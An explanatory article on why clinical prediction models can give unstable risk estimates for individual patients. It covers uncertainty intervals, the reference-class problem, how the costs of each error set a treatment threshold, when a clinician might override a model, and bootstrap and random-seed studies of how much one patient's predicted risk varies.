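# Uncertain predictions for individual patients, and when to override a medical model

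## What is an unstable prediction, and what can a clinician do about it?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms and test results, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer some event. Doctors use these models when considering a biopsy, a statin or an operation. Most models give only this probability, without indicating how firmly the evidence supports it. For some patients, the probability would have been quite different if the developers had trained the model on other patients, built it in another reasonable way or received slightly different measurements.

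The CRASH calculator, a web tool for patients with traumatic brain injury, prints a range beside its risk estimate. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, show its output for a hypothetical 54-year-old whose estimated risk of death or severe disability at six months is 59%, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Every value in that range means a high risk. They contrast it with an interval from 8.1% to 89.1%. If the interval around a similar estimate were that wide, the doctor would know very little, because the data would be consistent with both a low risk and a very high one. Both intervals describe uncertainty about the patient's risk and don't predict whether the patient will die or be severely disabled.

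Families and doctors act on such figures. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Moderate–Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (Muehlschlegel, Rajajee and colleagues, 2024) estimates that roughly 80% of deaths from these injuries occur in intensive care within two weeks, after withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. It rates CRASH "moderately reliable" and advises clinicians to tell families that the model's predicted probability is an estimate, "subject to considerable uncertainty".

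### From measurements to a recommendation

The MRC CRASH Trial Collaborators (2008), in *Predicting outcome after traumatic brain injury*, built the models behind the calculator from 10,008 adults in a trial of corticosteroids for head injury. The basic model uses four predictors: age, the Glasgow coma score (a bedside measure of consciousness that runs from 3 to 15), whether the pupils react to light, and whether the patient has a major injury elsewhere in the body. A second model adds five findings from a CT scan. Both are logistic regressions, which multiply each measurement by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a number between 0 and 1:

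risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a measurement and each b is a weight. The fitting procedure picks the weights that make the trial patients' outcomes most probable. For a 26-year-old in Argentina with a coma score of 11, one reactive pupil and no major injury elsewhere, the basic model gives a 10% risk of death within 14 days and a 23.9% risk of death or severe disability at six months. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a far more flexible function, but it also outputs a risk.

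The model's weights are estimates. Another 10,008 patients from the same population would have produced slightly different weights, which would have changed the predicted risk for the 54-year-old. The printed interval measures this variation, but not the additional variation from choosing different predictors or from hospitals recording them differently.

Instability is variation in one patient's predicted risk across equally defensible versions of a model. If the risk crosses the treatment threshold, the recommendation changes, which is called a decision flip. The threshold is the risk at which treating and not treating have equal expected value, and it depends on the harm of needless treatment and the benefit of needed treatment. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a general practitioner who considers a statin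 once a patient's estimated cardiovascular risk reaches 10%. Suppose the model in use puts a patient at 11%, but most models developed from other samples would put the same patient at 8% or 9%. The patient is then offered a statin because of which sample the developers happened to draw.

A prediction can flip even when the training data stay the same. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained the same neural network on the same patients a hundred times, changing only the random numbers that set its starting weights and the order of the training examples. Individual patients' predicted risks still changed between runs, and some crossed the threshold.

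CRASH has no built-in threshold, so doctors and families have to choose their own. The interval for the 54-year-old, 47.7% to 69.3%, is entirely above 30%, so it could be enough to settle a decision that uses 30% as the threshold. A decision that uses 60% could remain open, because 60% falls inside the interval.

### Discrimination and calibration

Developers judge a model mostly by its discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give higher risks to patients who have the event than to patients who do not. It is usually measured by the C statistic, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the event than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, so that among patients with a predicted risk of 30%,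 about 30% have the event. The CRASH models had C statistics above 0.80 in the trial's own patients and 0.77 in 8,509 patients from other studies. In the patients from other studies, calibration was excellent for the model that includes scan results and poorer for the basic one.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes a weather forecaster who works where it rains on half of all days and announces a 50% chance of rain every evening, regardless of the weather. These forecasts are calibrated but nearly useless. Checking discrimination as well would reveal the problem, but passing both checks still does not guarantee that a model's prediction for any one person is reliable.

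*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) shows why with six patients, three of whom will have the event. A model sorts them into a high-risk group of three, where two have the event, and a low-risk group of three, where one does. There are nine ways to do this, because the high-risk group can contain any two of the three patients who will have the event (three choices) and any one of the three who won't (three choices). All nine sortings have the same calibration and discrimination, so neither measure is a reason to prefer one. Yet no patient is in the same group in all nine. Each patient who will have the event is in the high-risk group in six sortings and in the low-risk group in three.

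*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) describes the simplest form of calibration, in which the predicted risks for a set of cases should add up to the number of events. Calibrated predictions show a decision-maker "how many events will occur, without telling you which ones", which is enough for a hospital planning its beds.

Real models behave the same way. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) varied how they modelled heart disease in English primary care, for instance which predictors they included and how they handled missing data. Individual predictions changed considerably, but the conventional performance measures did not detect this.

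*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that usefulness across a population is enough reason to adopt a model, even if an equally useful model would recommend treating different people. This is a sound argument for a policy of using the model, but it is less helpful for deciding how to treat a patient on whom the two models disagree.

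### Two ways to arrive at 50%

A prediction can be stable even when the outcome is uncertain, though the two are easy to confuse. If a hospital has records of 10,000 past patients whose measurements match those of a new patient, and 5,000 of them had the event, the new patient's predicted risk is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 51%. Another thousand records would hardly change that estimate, but nobody can tell whether the patient will have the event. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it concerns the outcome and would persist even if the doctor knew the risk exactly.

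If the hospital instead has only 20 matching records, ten of them with the event, the predicted risk is again 50%. But the interval runs from about 30% to 70%, and the next 20 patients could easily shift the estimate. This uncertainty is epistemic, which means it concerns the risk itself and better data or better models could reduce it. The prediction from 20 records is therefore unstable, even though it matches the well-supported 50% risk from 10,000 records.

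Models built on small samples can give patients unstable predictions. Riley and colleagues fitted a model of death after a heart attack to 500 patients, 35 of whom died. For one person, the model gave a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. The same method gave far more stable results when applied to 40,830 patients.

Sample size is only one source of epistemic uncertainty. Barreñada and colleagues call this source estimation uncertainty and add two others. Model uncertainty comes from developers' choices, such as whether to use regression or decision trees, and applicability uncertainty comes from differences between hospitals in their patients and in how they measure things. Larger datasets mainly reduce estimation uncertainty, and the intervals that calculators print usually reflect only that, so a prediction with a narrow interval can still be quite uncertain.

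Clinicians seem to find the distinction meaningful. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US prescribers about what autonomous prescribing software should show them when it hands over a case. They preferred a summary of the competing options when the evidence did not clearly favour one treatment, but their preference shifted towards no recommendation when the software had data on too few similar patients. The survey recorded stated preferences and did not test whether following them would improve patients' outcomes.

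### The reference-class problem

A patient's risk depends on the group the patient is compared with, which makes it hard to define a single "true risk" for a model to estimate. Dawid gives the example of Sam, who wants to know his risk of dying in the next 12 months. One answer is the death rate among people of Sam's age and sex who share his smoking habits. Matching on alcohol and exercise as well gives a different group with a different rate, and Sam belongs to both groups. Matching on everything about him does not help, because the group shrinks until it contains only Sam. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and Stern traces it to the logician John Venn in 1866.

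The CRASH calculator gives one risk when a doctor enters the four bedside predictors and another when the doctor adds the scan, for the same patient at the same moment. Both can be correct, because the first estimates how often patients with those four characteristics do badly and the second estimates this for patients who match on nine. Adding the scan also moves the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty, because a haematoma that would have counted as chance becomes something the doctor knows about.

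Models that share few predictors can disagree widely about the same patient. Stern cites a comparison of two intensive-care mortality models of similar quality that had only three predictors in common. Their estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points for about a fifth of patients. Stern concludes that individuals have no unique risk, and that this weakens the clinical case for using such estimates on them.

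Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, accept that nobody can observe an individual's probability, but argue that substantial disagreements between two good models need not be left unresolved. If the models disagree substantially on a sizeable share of patients, those disagreements identify a large group for which they predict different event rates. Counting the events in that group shows that at least one of the models is wrong. Correcting that model's predictions for the group makes it more accurate, and the comparison starts again. Each round reduces the error, so the process must stop, and it stops when the models agree on nearly everyone. This requires data on many patients, so a large registry could be enough, but Stern's six patients are too few.

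The procedure guarantees that the two models will agree on all but a few people, though they may agree while still being wrong. It also needs a shared dataset that both models can run on. Where the predictions still conflict, Roth and colleagues suggest consulting a panel of experts, or giving the person the benefit of the doubt if one prediction clearly favours them.

Höltgen would drop the idea of a true risk altogether. In this view, every probability, even the odds on a fair die, is the output of some method applied to a simplified description of the world. What matters is whether the predicted total matches the number of events across the cases that a decision-maker cares about equally. A clinician doesn't have to settle whether true risks exist, and can use "the patient's risk" to mean the frequency of the event among patients with the same recorded measurements, provided everyone knows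 which measurements those are. If two models disagree because only one of them uses the scan, that is usually a reason to get the scan and doesn't show that either model is based on too little data.

### Four responses

A clinician faced with an unstable prediction can follow the recommendation, override it, pass the case to someone else, or get more information. Doubt about the prediction does not by itself justify any of these.

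To follow the model, a clinician needs evidence that patients do better, on average, when doctors act on it, and that this patient resembles those patients. Sealed Envelope, which made the online CRASH calculator, states on its page that the predictions are based on average outcomes in adults with a coma score of 14 or less, within eight hours of injury. The case for following the model is weaker for someone who reaches hospital the next day, even if the interval is narrow. If the patient does fit, even an uncertain estimate may be the best guide available, because withholding treatment is also a choice that needs justifying.

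A clinician who overrides a model, by taking an action other than the one it recommends, needs a reason to think the other action is better. A wide interval rarely provides one, because the risk might be much higher or much lower than the estimate, but knowing about a specific error does. The MRC CRASH Trial Collaborators noticed that patients with a coma score of 3 died less often than patients with a score of 4, and suggested that hospitals may report sedated patients as a 3. A doctor who knows that sedation explains the score has reason to think the predicted risk is too high. Age may be another source of error. *Mortality and One-Year Functional Outcome in Elderly and Very Old Patients* followed 97 people in Norway aged 65 or over with severe brain injury. CRASH predicted an unfavourable outcome for every patient, and 72% had one. The sample was small, and the study measured outcomes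 at one year while CRASH predicts them at six months, but the errors were all too pessimistic. Making the model more stable would not have corrected this, because every version of a model can share the same bias.

There are two ways to pass a case on. In deferral, the model or a rule withholds the recommendation and leaves the decision to a clinician. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue in *Second opinion needed* that models should abstain in this way when their uncertainty is high. In escalation, a clinician sends the case to a more senior or specialised colleague, or to closer monitoring. Both require a reason to expect the recipient to decide better, such as an examination the model had no access to or experience with a rare condition. If a risk of 50% is well supported, a specialist can't predict the outcome better than anyone else without knowing something the measurements left out.

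More information is worth having if it could change the decision and will arrive in time. Riley and colleagues describe a predicted risk of prostate cancer of 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might decline a biopsy at any value in that range, so a further test would not change his decision. A healthy man of 40, with decades to gain from early treatment, might find 10% alarming and ask for the test.

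## How do the costs of each error set the treatment threshold?

A doctor who has to decide on treatment without knowing whether the patient has the disease faces four possible outcomes, because the patient may or may not have the disease and the doctor may or may not treat. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, credit the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer with first showing, in 1975, how the values of these four outcomes determine the treatment threshold.

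### The derivation

The benefit B is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. The harm H is how much worse off a patient without the disease is with treatment than without it. If the risk is p, treating gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p:

expected gain from treating = pB − (1 − p)H = (B + H)p − H = (B + H)(p − t), where t = H / (H + B)

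The gain is zero when the risk equals t, positive above it and negative below it. Only the ratio of H to B affects the threshold. If treatment does four times as much good to a patient with the disease as it does harm to a patient without it, t is 1/5, or 20%, whether the harm is a rash or a stroke. How much is at stake depends on the absolute sizes of H and B and on how far the risk is from the threshold. For a patient just above the threshold, treating is barely better than not treating, so the wrong choice does little harm on average.

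The formula assumes that the predicted risks are calibrated and that the doctor has no further test to order. If a test is available, the doctor needs two thresholds, one for testing and one for treating without a test. Pauker and Kassirer derived both in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with ADNEX, a model that uses the patient's age, a blood marker and ultrasound findings to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper measures the harm of each outcome as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill.

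| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | 15 | 5 |
| Do not operate | 95 | 0 |

Missing a cancer has a cost of 95 because treatment comes late and often from a surgeon who doesn't specialise in these tumours. Detecting a cancer early still has a cost of 15 because some patients do badly anyway. Removing a tumour that turns out to be benign has a cost of 5 because surgery can lead to complications such as a blood clot or an injured bowel. Leaving a benign tumour alone has no cost beyond a safe ultrasound scan.

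The benefit of operating on a malignant tumour is 95 − 15 = 80, and the harm of operating on a benign one is 5 − 0 = 5. The threshold is therefore 5/85, or about 5.9%. At that risk, both choices have an expected cost of 5.6. For a patient with a risk of 20%, operating has an expected cost of 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, compared with 0.2 × 95 = 19 for not operating. The difference of 12 matches the formula, 85 × (0.20 − 0.059).

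### What a threshold of 50% assumes

Many programs classify a patient as positive when the predicted risk exceeds 50%. This threshold implies that H equals B, meaning that treating a healthy patient does as much harm as treating a sick one does good. In the ovarian example, H would have to be 80 instead of 5, so the operation would kill or severely sicken four in five women with benign tumours. Dominitz and Manski call the 50% rule a convention and consider it justified only if the two kinds of error are equally harmful and the prediction model is correctly specified.

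The choice of threshold makes a large difference to patients. In the data that Wynants and colleagues used, 41% of the tumours were malignant. At a threshold of 6%, ADNEX correctly identified 98% of the malignant tumours and 61% of the benign ones. At 50%, it identified 76% of the malignant tumours and 90% of the benign ones. Among 1,000 such patients, the lower threshold would miss about 8 cancers and lead to about 230 needless operations, while the higher one would miss about 98 and lead to about 59. Based on the figures in the table, about 80 patients would die or become severely ill under the lower threshold and about 143 under the higher one.

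Some developers use a computer to find the threshold that misclassifies the fewest patients in their data, which was 31% for ADNEX. This method also treats the two errors as equally bad, and it assumes that correct decisions have no downsides. It adds another source of instability, because a different sample from the same population could give a different threshold. A patient's recommendation could then change even if her predicted risk stayed the same.

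### Preventive treatment and the risk of counting twice

The formula is easy to misapply when a model predicts a future event instead of a disease the patient already has. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of patients who have had a blood clot in a vein and could take the anticoagulant rivaroxaban to prevent another. In a trial, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2%. The drug also caused bleeding in an extra 4.8% of patients.

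The benefit used to set the threshold should leave out the chance of another clot, because the doctor already compares that chance with the threshold. The proportion of average patients in whom treatment prevents a clot, 0.812 × 7.1% = 5.8%, includes that chance, so using it as the benefit counts the chance twice. Dividing the 4.8% harm by 5.8% gives a threshold of 83%, which is implausibly high.

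Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by treating the first clot as proof of the disease, a predisposition to clots, and asking how high the risk of another clot must be to justify the drug. If a clot and a bleed are equally bad, the answer is the chance of harm divided by the proportion of events that the drug prevents. This is 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. (The match with the ovarian threshold is a coincidence.)

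The original formula gives the same result if H and B describe individual patients. If a clot and a bleed each count as one unit of harm, a patient who was never going to have another clot loses 0.048 on average by taking the drug, so H is 0.048. A patient who was going to have one gains 0.812 from the drug but loses the same 0.048, so B is 0.764. H/(H + B) is 0.048/0.812, or 5.9% again. The objection is a good reason to define the benefit carefully, but it doesn't undermine the threshold method.

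Patients' preferences can change this threshold a lot. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite evidence that most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some patients would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, and their threshold is 0.3%. Someone with a 3% risk of another clot should therefore take the drug if they fear clots that much, but decline it if they consider a clot and a bleed equally bad.

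### One threshold for women of every age

Guidelines often apply a single threshold to everyone. In the United States, doctors can use a National Cancer Institute calculator to estimate a woman's risk of developing invasive breast cancer within five years. If the risk is at least about 1.7%, guidelines suggest considering a preventive drug such as tamoxifen. This threshold had already been used in a large trial that began in 1992. *Tamoxifen for prevention of breast cancer* (1998) reports that the trial accepted women aged 35 to 59 if their predicted risk was at least 1.66%, and women of 60 or over whatever their risk. In the trial, tamoxifen roughly halved the incidence of invasive breast cancer.

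A trial's entry requirement determines whom it studies, and need not be the risk at which benefits and harms balance. Dominitz and Manski found no rationale for the 1.7% threshold in the documentation of a current guideline that uses it. They think it curious that the threshold ignores age and other illnesses, which may change the harm from a wrong decision. They point out that guidelines for bowel cancer screening, by contrast, imply a higher threshold for people aged 76 to 85 than for people aged 50 to 75, and effectively rule out screening after 85.

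Age matters a great deal for tamoxifen. Gail, Costantino and colleagues (1999), in *Weighing the risks and benefits of tamoxifen treatment for preventing breast cancer*, found that the drug's absolute risks of endometrial cancer, stroke and blood clots rise with age, and that younger women with an elevated risk of breast cancer benefit most. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that issues guidance on preventive care, used their work in *Breast Cancer* (2002) to estimate what would happen to 1,000 women who took tamoxifen for five years. These are its figures for women with one close relative who has had breast cancer:

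| Per 1,000 women over five years | Age 45 | Age 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of invasive breast cancer | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Invasive breast cancers avoided | 8 | 16 |
| Hip fractures avoided | fewer than 1 | 5 |
| Endometrial cancers caused | 1–2 | 21 |
| Strokes caused | 1 | 9 |
| Clots in the lung caused | 1–2 | 9 |

A fixed threshold therefore includes many women whom the drug would probably harm. *Estimates of the number of US women who could benefit from tamoxifen* (2003) estimated that 10.2 million American women aged 35 to 79 had a risk above the official cut-off of 1.67%, but that only about 2.4 million white women and 43,000 black women would get a net benefit. A Japanese study, *Economic evaluation of chemoprevention of breast cancer with tamoxifen and raloxifene*, modelled women with a risk of at least 1.66% and found that starting tamoxifen at 50 or 60 did not increase their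 quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life.

Dominitz and Manski show that knowing patients' risks exactly does not make up for using a threshold that suits them badly. Suppose half the patients should be treated if their risk is above 10%, and the other half only if it is above 90%. Using a 50% threshold for everyone can then lead to larger worst-case losses than ignoring the predictions and treating everyone in the first half and nobody in the second.

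### Overriding a recommendation when the risk is right

A program that recommends tamoxifen to every woman with a predicted risk of at least 1.66% would advise the 65-year-old in the table to take the drug and the 45-year-old not to. Even if both predicted risks are exactly right, a clinician could have good reason to override both recommendations.

Under the rule for preventive treatment, each woman's threshold is twice her chance of harm from tamoxifen, because the drug prevents half of the breast cancers. If all the events in the table are equally bad, the drug harms between 3 and 5 of every 1,000 women at age 45, so the threshold is between 0.6% and 1.0%, well below the younger woman's risk of 1.6%. At age 65, the drug causes 39 serious events and prevents 5 hip fractures, a net harm of 34 per 1,000, so the threshold is 6.8%, more than twice the older woman's risk of 3.2%. Including the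 less serious events that the Task Force also counted, such as clots in the leg and non-invasive cancers, would not change either decision.

Other facts about the patient could change the decision again. If the 65-year-old has had a hysterectomy, she can't develop endometrial cancer, so the net harm falls from 34 to 13 per 1,000 and her threshold falls to 2.6%. Her 3.2% risk is then high enough to justify the drug. Alternative drugs could also change the decision. The National Cancer Institute reports an analysis in which a similar drug, raloxifene, had a better balance of benefits and risks than tamoxifen for women with a uterus.

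The result also depends on treating every event as equally bad, and the patient may disagree. No woman in the large tamoxifen trial died of endometrial cancer. For the 65-year-old with a uterus, tamoxifen becomes worthwhile if she considers an endometrial cancer less than a seventh as bad as an invasive breast cancer. A clinician who overrides the program without asking how she weighs the two cancers replaces its threshold with another that may not fit her either.

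In 2013 the Task Force replaced its 2002 statement and put the threshold for likely benefit at a five-year risk of 3% or more. This higher cut-off would still exclude the 45-year-old and include the 65-year-old, so it would still be wrong for both on the 2002 estimates.

Using the right threshold can also show whether instability matters. The 45-year-old's predicted risk is 1.6%, just below the 1.66% threshold, so a slightly different version of the model might predict 1.7% and reverse the recommendation. But both predictions are above her own threshold of 1.0% or less, so the variation is no reason for her to hesitate. Her doctor should check the threshold before asking for a more precise prediction.

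Not every additional fact about a patient is worth obtaining. *Risk Prediction for Breast, Endometrial, and Ovarian Cancer in White Women* examined 784 premenopausal women in their early fifties who had a uterus and a breast cancer risk of at least 1.66%. Only three had a five-year risk of endometrial cancer of 2% or more. For the rest, calculating that risk individually would have been less likely to reveal an unusually large harm.

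### Doctors have different thresholds too

Thresholds also vary between doctors considering identical patients. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, gave 200 clinicians, mainly in the United States and Switzerland, short descriptions of patients with a randomly chosen probability of disease. The clinicians could rule the disease out, order tests or treat it as confirmed. For acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, US physicians were willing to treat without further tests at a probability of 76% and Swiss physicians at 58%. The Swiss thresholds were higher than the US ones for pneumonia (64% and 48%) and influenza (68% and 55%), but only the difference for acute coronary syndrome was statistically significant. Because the clinicians could order tests, their thresholds are probably higher than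 if they could only treat or not treat.

Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, studied a decision without that complication. They asked glaucoma specialists whether they would treat 50 simulated patients with raised eye pressure, and used the answers to calculate the five-year glaucoma risk at which each specialist was equally likely to say yes or no. The 56 calculated thresholds fell most often between 10% and 20%, close to the 10% and 15% that earlier work had recommended. A few specialists would have treated almost everyone, and a few almost no one. The average of 23% is partly an artefact, because the researchers had to assign a high threshold to three specialists who never recommended treatment. Some of the spread may reflect inconsistent answers, since the calculated risk explained only part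 of each specialist's choices.

The specialists all saw the same simulated patients, so differences between patients can't explain why they disagreed. A doctor's disagreement with a model's threshold is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is wrong for the patient. The case for an override is stronger if the doctor can name something that changes the harm or benefit for this patient, such as a hysterectomy, a previous stroke or a strong fear of surgery.

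### When the costs are hard to state

The most common objection to basing thresholds on costs and benefits is practical. Wynants and colleagues acknowledge that reliable figures for them are rare, and that figures from one place or period may not apply in another. For example, a needless referral does more harm where waiting lists are long, because it delays care for someone who needs it. Doctors and patients also tend to value costs and benefits differently. Boland and Lehmann add that physicians estimate risks poorly and that there is evidence they don't use thresholds to make decisions.

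Any treatment threshold implies a ratio of harm to benefit, even if nobody states it. Wynants and colleagues suggest an easier way to choose the ratio, which is to ask how many needless operations would be acceptable to find one cancer. An answer of 16 gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%, and an answer of 99 gives 1%. For severe illnesses the threshold is usually no higher than 50%, since missing a case is generally worse than treating a healthy person.

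A rough range is often enough to make the decision. If a patient would accept somewhere between 9 and 99 needless operations for each necessary one, her threshold is between 1% and 10%. If her predicted risk is 30%, she should have the operation wherever her threshold falls in that range. If her risk is 4%, she and her doctor need to discuss more carefully how bad each error would be for her. Developers can test a model across the same range by calculating its net benefit at each threshold, which weighs true positives against false positives.

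Dominitz and Manski treat the value of an outcome as a quantity that must be estimated, like the patient's risk. They consider a treatment that always cures the disease but has side effects, and score life from 0, for untreated disease, to 1, for good health without treatment. If life after treatment scores 0.95, the threshold is 1 − 0.95, or 5%. Overestimating that score by 0.03 would lower the threshold to 2%, which affects the decision as much as overestimating the patient's risk by three percentage points. An interval around the predicted risk therefore covers only part of the uncertainty about whether to treat.

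Wynants and colleagues accept that fixed risk groups, each with a recommendation, are useful in emergencies, when there may be no time for discussion. For slower decisions, they would rather give patients the predicted risk itself and let them set their own thresholds.

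## How much can the prediction for one patient vary?

A recommendation can change only if the predicted risk varies enough to reach the threshold. Researchers measure this variation by building many versions of a model and comparing the risks they predict for the same patient. The amount of variation depends on what the researchers change between versions.

### The training sample

Developers rarely have a second sample of patients, so they imitate one using a method called the bootstrap. From a dataset of 500 patients, a computer draws 500 at random, putting each patient back after the draw, so some patients appear several times and about a third don't appear at all. On this new sample, the developers repeat every step they took to build the original model, then use the new model to predict each original patient's risk. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* recommends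 doing this at least 200 times. The procedure comes from *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023), and later studies of ovarian tumours, heart attacks and blood clots build on it.

The paper applies the bootstrap to GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving treatments for heart attack. Of the 40,830 patients in its dataset, 2,851 died within 30 days. A logistic regression with eight predictors was very stable when fitted to all the patients. If the original model predicted a 20% risk of death for a patient, the bootstrap versions predicted between about 15% and 25%. The same method was far less stable when fitted to a random 500 of these patients, 35 of whom died. The bootstrap predictions for a patient with a 20% risk could then range from about 0% to 80%. In this small sample, the bootstrap risks differed from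 the original by 2.3 percentage points for the average patient and 14 points for the worst-affected patient. In the full dataset, the differences were 0.28 and 2.7 points.

The C statistic did not reveal this variation. It was slightly higher for the small-sample model (0.82) than for the large-sample one (0.80), and it stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 in 95% of the small sample's bootstrap versions. The number of deaths per weight the model had to estimate was a better warning. It was about 4 in the small sample, below the recommended minimum of 7 for this problem, and 356 in the full dataset.

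Instability also moved some predictions across a 10% threshold. Some patients with a 20% risk under the small-sample model had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below 10% in another version of the model. With the full dataset, patients were likely to cross the threshold only if their risk was already very close to 10%. These figures may be too low for small samples, because the bootstrap only reuses the patients in the sample, who may not represent the population.

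Barreñada and colleagues measured how sample size affects risk predictions for women with ovarian tumours. They started with 1,122 women who had surgery in Leuven, Belgium, and set aside 100 as a fixed test group. They used the rest to generate 100,000 synthetic patients with similar characteristics, so that they could repeatedly draw large training samples. Their preferred model was a logistic regression with six predictors: age, the tumour's diameter, how much of it is solid, the blood marker CA125, whether both ovaries are affected, and whether the tumour has small projections with blood flow. They trained it on 100 different samples, which gave each woman in the test group 100 predicted risks, and measured the range containing the middle 95% of those risks.

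With 400 patients per sample, slightly more than the recommended minimum of 359, this range averaged 22 percentage points. It fell to 10 points with 2,000 patients and 4 points with 10,000. At a threshold of 10%, an average of 6% of the models trained on 400 patients disagreed with the majority recommendation for a woman, compared with 1% of those trained on 10,000. But for one woman, 31% of the models disagreed with the majority even when trained on 10,000 patients.

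Larger samples helped less when the model was more flexible. Random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, still had an average range of 17 points with 10,000 patients. That is wider than the range for logistic regression with 2,000 patients.

### Random seeds

The random numbers used in training a neural network come from an initial value called a seed, and changing the seed can change the final model. Logistic regression has a single best set of weights, and a standard solver finds it every time.

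Miller and Blume compared the effect of changing the seed with that of changing the training sample. They retrained each model 100 times and measured the interval width, which is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a patient's 100 predicted risks. They also measured the decision flip rate, which is the proportion of all pairs of models that disagree about whether to treat the patient.

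If a share q of B models recommends treatment, then qB models disagree with the other (1 − q)B. That makes q(1 − q)B² disagreeing pairs out of B(B − 1)/2, so

flip rate = 2q(1 − q) × B/(B − 1) ≈ 2q(1 − q)

The flip rate is zero when all models agree and highest, at about one half, when they split evenly. It's easy to mistake for the proportion of models that dissent. If 10 of 100 models disagree with the rest, the flip rate is 18%, and if 27 disagree, it is 40%.

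Miller and Blume first used simulated patients, whose true risks they knew. The models used five predictors, two of them irrelevant, and the treatment threshold was about 53%. The logistic regression had 6 adjustable numbers, the smaller neural network 281 and the larger one 33,841. All three classified between 73% and 74% of new patients correctly, whether trained on 500 patients or 5,000. The table gives the results for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, just below the threshold.

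| Interval width in percentage points | New sample, 500 patients | New seed, 500 patients | New sample, 5,000 patients | New seed, 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Smaller neural network | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Larger neural network | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

With 500 patients, changing only the seed altered the larger neural network's predictions much less than resampling the whole training dataset did. The interval was 13.7 points wide with new seeds and 49.1 points wide with new samples. The flip rates were even further apart, at 6% and 40%, which correspond to about 3 and 27 models in 100 disagreeing with the rest. These results, from Miller and Blume's own paper, don't support their conclusion that seeds can matter about as much as resampling for neural networks.

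The claim is more reasonable for 5,000 patients, where changing the seed produced a spread 60% as wide as drawing new samples did. Collecting ten times as much data cut the variation from sampling by more than two-thirds but the variation from seeds by only about a third. The flip rate from seeds did not fall (6% and 7%). So seeds matter more relative to sampling as datasets grow.

The variation depends on the training method as well as the type of model. Miller and Blume also trained a logistic regression the way they trained the networks, with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps using a few patients at a time. With 5,000 patients, changing the seed gave this logistic regression an interval of 10.5 points, wider than the larger network's. The method can stop at slightly different weights each time, even though a single best set exists. Developers can avoid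 this by using a standard solver.

Developers can reduce this variation in neural networks by averaging the predictions from many seeds, which takes computing time but no new patients. Changing the training method may also help. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) trained a neural network in a way that pulls each prediction towards those of bootstrap versions of the model. In data from the Framingham heart study, this reduced their measure of instability from 0.088 to 0.057, so much of the variation remained.

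### Why wide variation may cause few flips

In the simulation, predictions varied most for patients with risks near 50%, which was also close to the threshold. In GUSTO-I, only 7% of patients died, and Miller and Blume used a threshold of about 7%. The neural networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression, but predictions varied most for high-risk patients, few of whom had predictions that crossed the threshold.

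The formula that turns a model's score into a risk accounts for much of this. The same change in the score moves a risk near 50% much further than a risk near 7%. Suppose retraining shifts the score by up to 0.5 in either direction. A 50% risk then ranges from 38% to 62%, while a 7% risk ranges from about 4% to 11%. The first range is more than three times as wide, but it stays far above the threshold, which falls within the second. High-risk patients were also rare in GUSTO-I, so the models had less data about them.

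A doctor who looked only for wide intervals would therefore flag many of the wrong patients. For high-risk patients, the variation may still affect another decision, such as whether to move the patient to intensive care, or what the doctor tells the family.

### Modelling choices

In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) compared five types of model using the same patients and the same six predictors, which included age, active cancer and the result of a blood test called D-dimer. Of the 6,087 patients, all with leg symptoms, 1,146 had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs and kill. Plain logistic regression, ridge regression and a neural network each had a C statistic of 0.84. A support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between patients with and without clots, reached 0.82, and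 a random forest 0.81.

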